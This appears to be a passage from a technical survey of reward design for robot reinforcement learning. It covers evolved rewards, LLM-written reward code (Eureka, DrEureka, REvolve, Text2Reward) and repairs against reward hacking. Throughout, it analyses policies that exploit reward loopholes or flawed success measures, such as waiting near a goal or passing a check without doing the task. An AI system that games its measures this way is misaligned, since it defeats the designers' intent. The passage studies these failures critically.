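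Sims's and Krcah's creatures show this failure in evolved behaviour, but the evidence for evolved rewards is weaker. The clearest candidate is Faust and colleagues' humanoid, which had to stand up. When they used height as the fitness, no policy fully stood, and the best ones rose to a steady crouch. When they used the benchmark's standard total reward, the search produced a humanoid that stood up but then kept falling over and getting up again. A designer would want neither result. Still, a humanoid that stayed upright would presumably have scored better on height than one that crouched, so the search may just have failed to find a good enough reward.

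Faust and colleagues chose height because a sparse fitness would have given the search too little information. Few agents reached the standing height of about 1.4 metres, and many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. A pass-or-fail fitness would have scored all of these as failures. The designers still had to decide how to credit partial progress, but they did so in the fitness function instead of the reward.

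In the path-following task, the search could also change part of its own fitness function. It adjusted the radius within which the robot counted as having reached a waypoint. With a larger radius, the same driving can count as reaching more waypoints. Chiang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the search can find a radius that suits the robot's abilities. The final radius was 37 cm, a reasonable value, and the robot did well in the new buildings. But the training scores of 0.56 and 0.26 may not be directly comparable.

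### Rewards that suit one learner or one world

An evolved reward is chosen for how well one particular algorithm learns from it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define a reward function as optimal only for a given agent, fitness function and range of environments. A reward that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may be useless or harmful to another.

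The weights from Faust and colleagues' search are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. When the walker's fitness was distance, the effort penalty was about twice the weight on speed under SAC and about a fifteenth of it under PPO. However, they didn't train either algorithm with the other's weights, and many different weightings might work equally well. The best direct evidence is still the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which changing the discount factor altered the ranking of reward functions.

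A reward could also overfit the training environments. None of these experiments showed this, and the navigation results are evidence against it, since the robot trained in one small building and then drove through three much larger ones. A building with corridors and corners is probably representative of others like it. A reward evolved for lifting one shape of block might transfer less well to other shapes.

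### Rewards that are hard to read

An engineer can check a handwritten reward function by asking what each term is for. The weights that Chiang and colleagues published are harder to check. In the path-following task, the penalty for a collision equals the time penalty for 973 steps. In the point-to-point task, which uses the same robot, it is about a quarter of the time penalty for a single step. Nothing in the weights shows why collisions should matter so little in the second task.

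The point-to-point weights also seem to contain a loophole. At each step the robot loses 0.446 for time and 0.333 for every metre to the goal, but gains 0.671 for every metre to the nearest obstacle. Suppose it stops 1 metre from the goal and 3 metres from any obstacle. Leaving aside the turning term, which is zero for a robot that isn't turning, it earns

−0.446 − 0.333 + 3 × 0.671 = 1.234 per step.

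The robot receives a reward of 16.081 for reaching the goal. If reaching the goal ends the rollout, and ignoring discounting, the robot would receive more than that by waiting for 14 steps, which take less than three seconds. The butter robot stayed beside the plate because of the same trade-off. Chiang and colleagues report no such waiting, and their robot usually reached its goal. The search selected weights that worked with the policies DDPG learned in 5 million steps, and a stronger learner might learn to wait.

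Even a reward function of only four numbers can be hard to interpret. The best one from the food-and-water grid doubles the reward for having just eaten if the agent is thirsty, for no obvious reason. Singh and colleagues left the two non-hungry conditions out of their analysis of thirst because those conditions were so rare, so the difference may have had little effect on fitness. Formulas from genetic programming could be much harder to interpret, since the programs can take almost any form. However, the argument that evolved rewards are less readable rests on a few examples, and none of these researchers tested whether engineers could spot a fault in one.

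### Little evidence from manipulation

None of these reward searches involved handling an object. Chiang and colleagues used a Fetch robot, but only to drive around. The more recent *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that inherit reward functions from their parents and hunt for food in a two-dimensional world. The examples of the disabled gripper and the arm with the dead motor did involve robot arms, but in both the algorithm evolved the behaviour directly rather than a reward function.

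Manipulation may be harder for this kind of search. A humanoid that walks a little further gets a slightly better score, so most candidates can be ranked from the start. An arm that never grasps the block scores zero under a success test, whatever its reward function. The search would need a graded fitness, such as the block's height, which can be gamed, as the Lego arm showed. Most later work on robot hands and arms generates candidates differently. In Eureka, for example, a language model writes the reward code, and the search keeps the versions with the highest task success.

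## Eureka: reward code written by a language model and chosen by task success

A large language model can supply an evolutionary search with better candidate rewards because its training text includes a lot of program code. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write whole reward functions, trained a policy with each one, and kept the rewards whose policies did the task best. The two-level search is the same as AutoRL's, but GPT-4 can rewrite any part of the reward formula, while AutoRL adjusted only the weights. In 23 of the 29 test tasks, a robot arm or hand handles an object.

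### How the search works

To start the search, people give Eureka a short description of the task, the code of the simulated environment, and a success measure for scoring trained policies.

1. A script cuts the environment's code down to the part that computes the robot's observations. This part contains the names of the available variables, such as the fingertip positions. GPT-4 receives it with the task description and some general tips, but without the human-written reward or the formula of the success measure.
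2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some don't run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 did.
3. PPO trains a policy with each working reward function, and the success measure scores the policies.
4. For the best reward function, a program lists the value of each reward term at several points in training, along with the success score and the length of the rollouts. Ma and colleagues call this text summary *reward reflection*.
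5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and its summary, and writes 16 new versions. The search returns to step 3.

Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so they tried up to 400 reward functions for each task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. They then trained five new policies with the winning reward to produce the reported score.

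Along with the summary, GPT-4 is advised to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It is also advised to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and to shrink any term that is much larger than the others. Human experts do much the same by trial and error. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates, with revision in between, also gave better rewards than a single batch of 32.

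### An example reward and its revision

Here is an invented reward in the style of Eureka's output, for the arm that has to lift a block by 10 cm.

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, block_pos, start_height):
    distance = torch.norm(gripper_pos - block_pos, dim=-1)
    height = block_pos[:, 2] - start_height

    reach_temp = 0.1
    reach_reward = torch.exp(-distance / reach_temp)
    lift_reward = height

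    total_reward = reach_reward + lift_reward
    return total_reward, {"reach_reward": reach_reward,
                          "lift_reward": lift_reward}
```

The reach term is 1 when the gripper is at the block and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The last line returns each term separately so that the program can record it. Suppose this is the best of the first 16, and its summary is:

| | Start | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
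|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach_reward | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| lift_reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The arm has learned to reach the block, but the lift term has barely moved. Raising the block by the full 10 cm adds only 0.10 per step, and letting the gripper slip 1 cm away from the block costs almost as much. GPT-4 might change two lines:

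```python
    lift_reward = torch.clamp(height / 0.10, 0.0, 1.0)
    total_reward = 0.5 * reach_reward + 5.0 * lift_reward
```

A full lift now earns 5 per step, and the same slip reduces the reward by about 0.05. If the new policy lifts the block in 70% of attempts, the new reward replaces the old one. Lifting was already the best behaviour under the first reward, so the learner was stuck, but the search can continue without anyone working that out.

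### Results on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks come with the simulator Isaac Gym. They include making robots walk, flying a drone, opening a cabinet drawer with a robot arm and turning a cube with a robot hand. In the other 20, two simulated hands work together, for example to stack blocks or pass an object. The tasks cover 10 types of robot. Each task has a reward function written by the benchmark's developers, which served as the human baseline.

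Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human-written ones on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%). The paper's abstract describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of the tasks, but the count includes ties.

The other headline figure, an average improvement of 52%, uses a normalised score for each task:

score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

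The three quantities are the results of policies trained with Eureka's reward, with the human-written reward, and with the success measure as the reward. A score of 1 means Eureka matched the human reward, and the average was 1.52. Before averaging, the researchers raised scores below 0 to 0 and cut scores above 3 to 3, because a few were extremely high; one of Eureka's drawer-opening rewards scored 11.98. Capping the high scores reduces the average, but raising negative scores to 0 hides how badly Eureka did on any task where its reward produced a worse policy than the success measure did.

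The human rewards had one advantage in the comparison, because the benchmarks' training settings had been tuned to work with them. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same measure that later scored the winner, and some of the human rewards were poor.

The reward for pouring from a kettle into a bucket is an example. It subtracts the total distance of one hand's fingertips from the kettle's handle, and that of the other hand's from the bucket's handle. When both totals are under 0.7 metres, it adds a term for bringing the spout to the bucket:

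0.5 − 2 × (distance from spout to bucket).

This term is negative whenever the distance is more than 25 cm, so the reward drops by 0.3 if the hands take hold while the spout is 40 cm away. In the training run that Ma and colleagues report, the average total for the hand at the bucket was above 0.7 at nine of the ten recorded points, but the success rate never passed 1%. The policy may have learned to keep the hands just outside the limit.

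In a separate experiment, GPT-4 started from this human reward. It changed the spout term to 5 × (1 − 2 × distance), which stays positive up to 50 cm away instead of 25 cm, and made the fingertip terms much weaker. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. In its explanation, GPT-4 mentioned rescaling the terms but not the negative values, so it may have fixed the problem by accident. Even though success was near zero, the summary gave GPT-4 information that a search using only success scores would not have had.

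When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward, it outperformed both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

The researchers also used Eureka to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. The hand first practised turning the pen to random orientations, using a reward written by GPT-4. It then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make a spin, and learned to complete many spins in a row. Neither a hand trained on the sequence from scratch nor one that had only practised random orientations completed a single spin. As with the Lego arm, success depended on the order of practice, which people chose. The experiment didn't test a human-written reward, which might also have worked.

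### How the rewards compare with human ones

To check whether GPT-4 was merely reproducing familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues computed both the Eureka reward and the human reward at every step of a training run that used the Eureka reward, then measured the correlation between the two. Across the nine Isaac tasks, most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively but performed much better than the human rewards. The researchers conclude that Eureka can find design principles that contradict human intuition.

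The printed code suggests more ordinary explanations for two of the negative correlations. One is the drawer task, where the correlation was −0.30. The reward has two terms for approaching the handle, worth at most 1 each, and a third equal to exp(20 × opening), with the opening in metres. The third term is 1 for a closed drawer, 7.4 at 10 cm, 55 at 20 cm and about 2,400 at 39 cm, where the success test passes. The arm therefore gains very little by waiting at the handle compared with opening the drawer. A reward this steep can correlate poorly with one that rises evenly, even if both favour opening the drawer.

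In the other case, where the correlation is −0.26, a hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation. The simulator describes an orientation by four numbers, and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. GPT-4's code multiplies each of the cube's numbers by the target's corresponding number and adds the products. The result, *q*, is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The rotation term is exp(−0.5 × min(*q*, 1 − *q*)).

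| Cube's orientation | *q* | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 1 | 1.00 |
| 120° away | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180° away | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° away | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| Matches the target | −1 | 1.65 |

A cube half a turn away earns as much as a perfect match when *q* is positive, but the reward rises steadily towards a match when *q* is negative. According to a comment in the code, *q* lies between 0 and 1, so GPT-4 apparently overlooked the negative values. The reward still scored 1.45, well above the human-written one, but it looks more like a coding error that left the task learnable than a new principle.

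### Feedback in words

For a running humanoid, the success measure is speed, which doesn't capture whether the gait is natural or stable. Ma and colleagues therefore tried a version without a success measure, in which GPT-4 wrote one reward per round and a person watched the result and commented in everyday language.

| Round | What happened | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The humanoid moved forward in squat jumps | Forward running |
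| 2 | It walked like a duck, with alternating legs and a very low torso | Upright running |
| 3 | It hopped on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | GPT-4 left out the penalty for a low torso that it had added in round 3 | The penalty back |

The humanoid moved forward each time, but in a way the person hadn't thought to rule out. The code also didn't always match GPT-4's description. The term for "alternating leg movements" rewards the difference between two joint readings at a single moment, so a humanoid could get the reward by holding a fixed pose.

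The researchers then showed videos of the final humanoid and the best one from ordinary Eureka to 20 students who weren't involved in the project. Fifteen preferred the one trained with comments, although it was slower, scoring 5.58 on the speed measure against 7.53 for the other.

### Where the specification went

In Eureka, a language model writes the shaped reward, but people still write the success measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka can't define good performance for itself. In the kettle task, the measure checks only whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. A kettle held upright beside the bucket passes without pouring anything, so the 91% is how often the hands brought the spout to the bucket. In another task, the hands have to pick up a block and put it in a bucket, and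 the measure checks whether the two are within 20 cm of each other. The hands could pass by leaving the block next to the bucket or by bringing the bucket to the block, much as the Fetch arm moved the table.

People also write the task description, which affects the rewards GPT-4 proposes. But the search selects rewards by the success measure and doesn't check that a policy follows the description. One two-handed task is named DoorOpenInward, but its description, which GPT-4 received word for word, specifies closing an open door. By the task's measure, a policy succeeds when the door handles are more than half a metre apart, which presumably means that the door is open. A reward for closing the door would score zero, and the search would discard it.

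The third place where people's choices enter is the environment's code, because Eureka's instructions allow GPT-4 to use only the variables in that code. If none of them records whether a hand is gripping an object, the reward has to use a substitute, such as the object's height. The designers of the Lego task made that substitution, and a language model with the same variables could do the same.

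### What selection by success removes and what it misses

Selecting rewards by task success removes those that let a policy earn points without doing the task. If GPT-4 had written the Lego arm's faulty grasp reward and the success measure had been the stack test, a policy that only flipped the brick or held it forever would have scored zero. Any reward that led to stacking would have replaced the faulty one. The butter robot that waited beside the plate would also have scored zero. This holds whether the reward was wrong or the learner got stuck, because the search scores what the policy does.

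Like the search for evolved rewards, Eureka can't correct a fault in the success measure. The published stack test doesn't check which way up the brick is, so a reward that taught the arm to stack bricks upside down could get a perfect score. In a later project, a humanoid threw a package it was supposed to push. Errors in the simulated physics, such as overlapping parts, can cause the same problem.

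A search this large is also more likely to find such a fault. Suppose that one reward function in 100 leads to a policy that exploits a loophole in the measure. If 400 candidates were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. If that policy scores higher than those that do the task as intended, the search keeps its reward function and prompts GPT-4 for variations on it. Ma and colleagues don't report such a case, but they scored their policies with these same measures, which would have counted an exploit as a success.

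Errors in the reward code can survive too, as long as the policy does well. In one printed example, GPT-4 added a penalty for turning the cube too fast. Above a speed of 5, the penalty is

exp(−10 × (speed − 5)),

which *shrinks* as the cube speeds up. It is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.01 at 5.5. The cube could avoid the penalty by turning faster. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 targets reached in a row, perhaps by chance, since each score came from a single training run. A stronger learner, or one with more time, might use the gap.

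An engineer can at least find such errors by reading the code. Ma and colleagues present a Eureka reward as an example of clean, readable code, next to a cluttered one written by a human. The task is to push two blocks to two separate goals, but the Eureka reward uses a single object position and rewards its closeness to both goals, so it has no term for the second block. Ma and colleagues don't report this reward's score.

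### DrEureka and safety terms in the prompt

Most of the same researchers then used the method on physical robots. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on motor effort lowers that score, so the search tends to select rewards without one. Adding penalties to the winning reward afterwards would mean defining them by hand, and too large a penalty makes the robot overly cautious. The researchers therefore ask for safety in the task description and leave GPT-4 to balance the reward terms.

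The task description for a four-legged robot specifies a running speed of 2 metres per second, steady movement, a torso height of about 0.34 metres and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies five terms, each between 0 and 1, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Even if the robot runs fast, the reward is low when any other term is close to 0.

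DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how widely to vary physical properties, such as friction and the robot's mass, in the simulator during training. This variation, called *domain randomisation*, is meant to help the policy cope with the differences between simulation and reality. The researchers tested the policies on a real 5-metre track.

| Reward | Varied physics in training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
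| Eureka, without safety instructions | no | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | no | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 physics settings | yes | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best setting | yes | 1.83 |
| Human-designed | yes | 1.32 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the safety instructions, because both policies trained without varied physics. The Eureka policy couldn't walk at all on the real robot. However, the comparison covers only one task and one reward from each method.

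The safety instructions changed which rewards GPT-4 proposed, but the search still chose among them using a success measure that depended only on speed. If GPT-4 had proposed a reward without safety terms, and the policy trained on it had run closer to the target speed than the others, the search would have selected that reward.

In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds for the cube, so Ma and colleagues capped the speed counted in the success measure at 0.25 radians per second. This prevents the search from favouring a reward just because it leads to false readings. They write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning the cube faster than that, but the printed reward function keeps increasing above 0.25, although more slowly.

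On the real hand, the best of the 16 policies turned the cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, against 3.24 for the human-designed version. The 16 policies averaged 4.67 radians and held the cube for about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed one held it for the full 20 seconds. The researchers had no way to pick the best policy in simulation, so they had to try all 16 on the robot.

The description also had to supply information missing from the code. In the task where the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball, GPT-4 couldn't see the part of the simulator that calculated the motor forces, so the prompt included a note that these values would be large and should be multiplied by about 0.00001.

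### REvolve and human preferences

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that Eureka's need for a success measure creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because people who could write a good measure of success could write a good reward just as easily.

This is true of some tasks but not others. It's much easier to check whether one brick is on top of another than to decide how much reward an arm should get for each step towards putting it there. The sparse reward for stacking was simple to write, but the Lego arm learned nothing from it when it began from ordinary starts. Of REvolve's three test tasks, opening a door with a simulated hand has an obvious success test, but people may find it hard to write even the final check for good driving.

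In REvolve, people watch pairs of 30-to-40-second videos, each showing a different policy, and choose the better one or call a tie. The Elo system, which also ranks chess players, turns these choices into a score for each policy. Beating a highly rated policy raises the score more than beating a weak one. People also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward. The revised reward is still readable code, unlike a neural network trained on human choices.

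Hazra and colleagues also changed the search. Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, which they think can leave it stuck refining a poor design. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards. GPT-4 makes each new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. The new reward joins its group if it scores at least the group's average, and rewards occasionally move between groups. Hazra and colleagues report that this search does considerably better than Eureka when both use the same number of candidates per round.

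People watching a video could notice an upside-down brick or a kettle that never tips, even if nobody had written a test for it. But they can't see motor forces, and they may prefer a motion that just looks good. They also have to watch new videos in every generation, while a coded success measure takes almost no effort to rerun.

### Newer language models

Eureka used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The weaker GPT-3.5 produced worse rewards, but they still matched or beat the human-written ones on most of the Isaac tasks, so the method doesn't depend entirely on having the strongest model.

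Researchers who use newer models still test many candidates. *MLREF* (2026) compares its method with Eureka using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that reasons before it answers. *MLREF* runs its whole search three times per task and keeps the best reward, to reduce the effect of chance in the model's output. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) classifies the ways generated rewards become misspecified, and uses measurements from training to flag these failures while the model revises the code.

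*RDA* (2026) reruns Eureka with GPT-5. Its prompt includes the success condition, which the original Eureka prompt left out, and an instruction to write a large one-time reward for success along with terms scaled between 0 and 1. If the one-time reward were too small, the robot could earn more by waiting than by finishing the task, as the butter robot did.

*RDA* also proposes changing the feedback the model receives on each attempt. Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, so GPT-4 cannot distinguish two policies with the same numbers, even if one pours from the kettle and the other just holds it near the bucket. In *RDA*'s method, a model that can interpret images examines the rollouts themselves to identify what went wrong and which parts of the task the robot completed.

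## Rewards a language model writes in one attempt

Eureka tries up to 400 reward functions per task and discards nearly all of them. This requires a simulator fast enough to train hundreds of policies. Engineers without such a simulator have to use the language model's first draft, or a few revisions of it, so the quality of each draft matters more.

### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, limited what the model could get wrong. People wrote a fixed set of reward terms for each robot, and GPT-4 chose which terms to use and what target to set for each. The reward always has the form

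reward = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …),

where each r is the gap between some quantity and its target, and each w is a weight. For a robot hand, the quantities include the distance between two objects, an object's height and how far a drawer is open.

GPT-4 works in two stages. Told to open a drawer, it first completes a set description in everyday language: the palm should move close to the drawer handle, and the drawer should be open. It then turns the description into code:

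```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

Yu and colleagues used a planner instead of training a policy. At every step, the planner simulates possible action sequences, starts the best one and then plans again. A person can therefore watch the result straight away and ask for changes.

They tested the system on nine tasks for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. GPT-4 wrote 10 rewards per task, and the planner ran each one 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% when GPT-4 had to combine ready-made movements instead.

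Without the first stage, GPT-4 often wrote a reward only for the drawer being open and left out the term for approaching the handle. That reward is still correct, because it is highest when the drawer is open. But like a sparse reward, it gives the planner no signal until the hand touches the drawer.

Another gap appears in a longer example, in which a person asked the robot to put an apple in the drawer. GPT-4's reward favours moving the palm to the apple and the apple to the centre of the drawer, but not letting go, so the person had to ask for that in a separate instruction.

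The planner also found motions too fast for a real arm. For the physical robot, Yu and colleagues wrote another reward term by hand, which penalises fast movement and encourages the gripper to stay open until it is near the object.

### Writing free code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 write any reward function it could express in Python. It described the simulated world to GPT-4 in a compact list of objects and functions. One function checks whether the gripper is holding an object, so GPT-4 didn't have to rely on the object's height the way the Lego designers did.

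On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with GPT-4's rewards performed about as well as or better than policies trained with the benchmarks' expert-written rewards. These results measure first attempts more directly than Eureka's do, because there was no search among drafts. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which if anything gave those rewards an advantage. In some runs, however, GPT-4 was also given an expert's reward for a similar task.

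Xie and colleagues checked 200 drafts by hand and found coding errors in 10 to 13% of them, such as references to variables that don't exist. Sending the error message back to GPT-4 reduced the rate to almost zero. These mistakes are the easiest to deal with because they stop the program, whereas a reward function that runs but trains the wrong behavior produces no error message.

In one such case, an arm had to place one cube on another and let go. It picked up the cube, put it in place and kept holding it. The instruction said explicitly that the gripper must release the cube, and GPT-4's code included this in its success condition:

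| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The cube is in place, at rest and released | 5 |
| The gripper holds the cube in place | up to 3 |
| The gripper is next to a cube it isn't holding | up to 1 |

Suppose that the rollout continues after success and that a failed release knocks the cube off, leaving the hand beside it. If a release succeeds with probability *p*, it is better than holding on when

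5*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* > 0.5.

An arm that usually drops the cube therefore learns to keep holding it, as the Lego arm did. On this assumption, the reward is correct but the learner is stuck. If success ended the rollout, the reward would be wrong, because the arm would get 5 once for letting go but 3 at every step for holding on.

A person who saw only the video and the learning curve then told GPT-4 that the robot should release the cube. In the revised code, holding the cube in place earns about 5 and releasing it earns 10. On the same assumptions, this change lowers the break-even probability only to 0.44. The arm now succeeded some of the time. In a second round of feedback, the person asked for a denser reward, and the success rate approached 100%. The feedback helped less when GPT-4 had started without an expert's example.

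Some of GPT-4's rewards worked better because they required less of the robot. The expert's reward for opening a cabinet door has a last stage in which the door comes to rest. One of GPT-4's versions left this stage out, and the arm learned faster. For turning on a tap, a version that let the arm push the handle from one side worked better than one that rewarded a proper grasp. Whether these changes are improvements depends on whether the user needs the door to come to rest or the arm to grasp the handle.

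Xie and colleagues tested how much the freedom to write code matters by removing every "if" statement from the expert rewards, which left a plain sum of terms like the one in Yu and colleagues' template. The plain sums worked about as well as GPT-4's unaided drafts on three easier tasks and failed on three harder ones. This is a harsh test of templates, because the experts hadn't tuned their terms to work as a plain sum. Still, a fixed sum can't easily reward the arm for holding the cube until it is in place and then for letting go.

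### A reward for sliding a puck

Two students on a Stanford University course compared first-draft rewards with refined ones on only two of the Fetch tasks, pick-and-place and sliding. Although this was coursework, they measured more than most published studies of generated rewards do: how often the arm succeeded, how closely the reward tracked success and how roughly the arm moved.

GPT-4o wrote one reward function for each task. For pick-and-place, the reward is 1 when the object is within 5 cm of the target and minus the distance otherwise. For sliding, it is

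reward = −(distance from puck to target) − 0.01 × (size of the action),

with no bonus for success. The students then had GPT-4o refine both rewards in a search like Eureka's. They trained every policy for up to 500,000 steps with SAC and hindsight replay, and tested it on 100 rollouts.

| Task | Reward | Success | Correlation of reward with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | First draft | 14% | 0.28 |
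| Sliding | Refined | 64% | 0.87 |
| Pick-and-place | First draft | 37% | 0.88 |
| Pick-and-place | Refined | 52% | 0.96 |

The correlation is between each rollout's total reward and whether the rollout succeeded. It is 1 if all successful rollouts have the same total and all failed ones share a lower total, and 0 if the average total is the same for both groups.

Refinement helped much more with sliding. The students attribute this to the missing success bonus, without which a puck that stops just short of the target earns almost as much as one that reaches it. They treat the first sliding reward as the one clear case of misalignment in their experiments.

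### Does a low correlation show gaming?

A low correlation can occur even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. The three invented rollouts below use the first sliding reward without its small action term. In each, the puck moves steadily for 20 steps and then lies still for 30.

| Puck starts at | Puck stops at | Success (within 5 cm) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 4 cm | yes | −4.5 |
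| 30 cm | 6 cm | no | −5.3 |
| 60 cm | 4 cm | yes | −7.3 |

From the same starting point, the hit earns slightly more reward than the miss, as it should. But the successful shot from 60 cm earns less than the failed one from 30 cm, because the puck spends longer far from the target. Differences in starting distance, which the arm can't control, can therefore weaken the correlation.

Rare success also lowers the correlation. If total rewards followed a bell curve and the successful rollouts were exactly the top 14%, the correlation would still be only about 0.64.

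A better policy would probably have scored higher under this reward. From any starting point, the arm does best by getting the puck onto the target quickly. The action penalty has little effect on this, since it is at most 0.02 per step, the same as the penalty for 2 cm of distance. This suggests that the reward is hard to learn from rather than that it favours the wrong behaviour. Andrychowicz and colleagues had likewise failed to train the arm on the Fetch tasks with distance-based rewards, even with hindsight replay.

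Gaming is still possible, because a distance reward can be higher for consistent near misses than for a mixture of hits and bad misses. Scoring the refined policy's rollouts with the first reward would show whether this happened. If they earned less than the first policy's rollouts, the first reward was wrong.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a reward is good either. A large success bonus separates successful rollouts from failed ones almost automatically, so the correlation can be high even if the arm hardly ever succeeds. The students' attempts to repair the rewards produced two examples.

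### Three repairs and their side effects

The students tried three ways of preventing reward hacking and rough motion. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), engineers also use two of them when training language models: combining several rewards and staying close to a reference policy.

The table gives the results for pick-and-place. "Large actions" is the share of steps on which the size of the action exceeded a limit, and "jerky steps" is the share on which the change in action from the previous step exceeded a limit.

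| Training | Success | Correlation | Large actions | Jerky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined reward alone | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Minimum of three rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Pull towards a reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The first repair is a *reward ensemble*. GPT-4o writes three reward functions, and the arm receives the lowest of their three values at each step. A behaviour that exploits a mistake in one function then gains nothing unless the other two also reward it. But taking the minimum can also remove the guidance that shaping provides. Suppose two of the functions rise from 0.2 to 0.6 as the arm brings the object closer, while the third stays at −1 until the task is done. The arm then receives −1 until it finishes the task, which is in effect a sparse reward. The students likewise conclude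 that the combined reward was too conservative or too sparse to learn from.

A success rate of 3 or 4% may mean that the arm had learned nothing. Some randomly chosen targets probably lie within 5 cm of where the object starts, so an arm that never touches the object would pass those tests. If the reward includes a success bonus, these rollouts earn it at every step and end with far higher totals than the rest. That would explain correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 for policies that almost never succeed.

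The second repair subtracts a penalty whenever a quantity *v* exceeds its limit *τ*:

penalty = *c* × max(0, *v* − *τ*)².

The reward penalises large or jerky actions, the object's speed, dropping the object and slamming it on the table. Grasping involves contact and repeated small corrections, so a policy that tries to grasp early in training is penalised long before it succeeds. Even with penalties a tenth as strong, the success rate was only 27%. The standard penalties almost eliminated jerky steps but nearly quadrupled the share of large actions, which they were also meant to reduce. The arm may have been pushing steadily in one direction, which would produce large but smooth actions, but this is only a guess.

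The third repair uses a reference policy trained with the sparse reward. During training, the arm loses reward in proportion to how much its choice of actions differs from the reference policy's, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. With a weak penalty, success rose from 52% to 93%, but the share of jerky steps more than doubled. The success test doesn't measure smoothness, and evidently neither the refined reward nor the reference policy enforced it.

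It isn't clear why the pull helped. The reference policy may already have been able to do much of the task, since hindsight replay works well with sparse rewards. If so, much of the 93% success rate would be due to the sparse reward rather than the reward GPT-4o wrote. But a pull 10 times as strong reduced success to 17%, and one 100 times as strong reduced it to 4%, which would be hard to explain if the reference policy were good. The reference policy's own success rate would help settle this.

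All three repairs did much less harm on sliding. Success fell from 64% to 52% with the ensemble, 62% with the penalties and 58% with the pull. All three made the motion smoother, and the penalties reduced jerky steps from 14.3% to 4.8%. Hitting a puck needs one controlled movement and no grasp, so limits on rough motion interfere less with it. Testing the penalties only on sliding would have given little indication of the harm they did to pick-and-place.

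### Kinds of mistakes in first drafts

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests many more drafts, but mostly outside robotics. Nine of its 13 environments are grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares and may have to find keys and open doors. Two others simulate running or hopping robots. The last two simulate robot arms that only have to bring their tip to a point, so no robot handles an object in any experiment.

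The paper sorts faulty drafts into three kinds:

- **Reward flooding.** The agent can collect small rewards at every step, and these outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts.
- **Misunderstanding the environment.** The code misreads what a number means or uses a variable that doesn't exist. For instance, in these grid worlds action 0 turns the agent left, but some drafts treated the action numbers as compass directions.
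- **Weak shaping.** The extra rewards are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and hard to distinguish from a learner that had simply failed.

The first two kinds also occur with robots. The agent that walked in circles closely resembles Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, and Eureka's cube reward was based on a misreading of the numbers that describe an orientation. Another flooded draft resembles the reward that kept the Lego arm holding its brick. This draft gave the agent 0.2 for picking up a key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step it held the key while the door was closed. By waiting 25 steps, the agent received as much as it would for opening the door. After three revisions, in which the language model removed the holding bonus and made other changes, success rose from 29% in a short test to 99% in full training.

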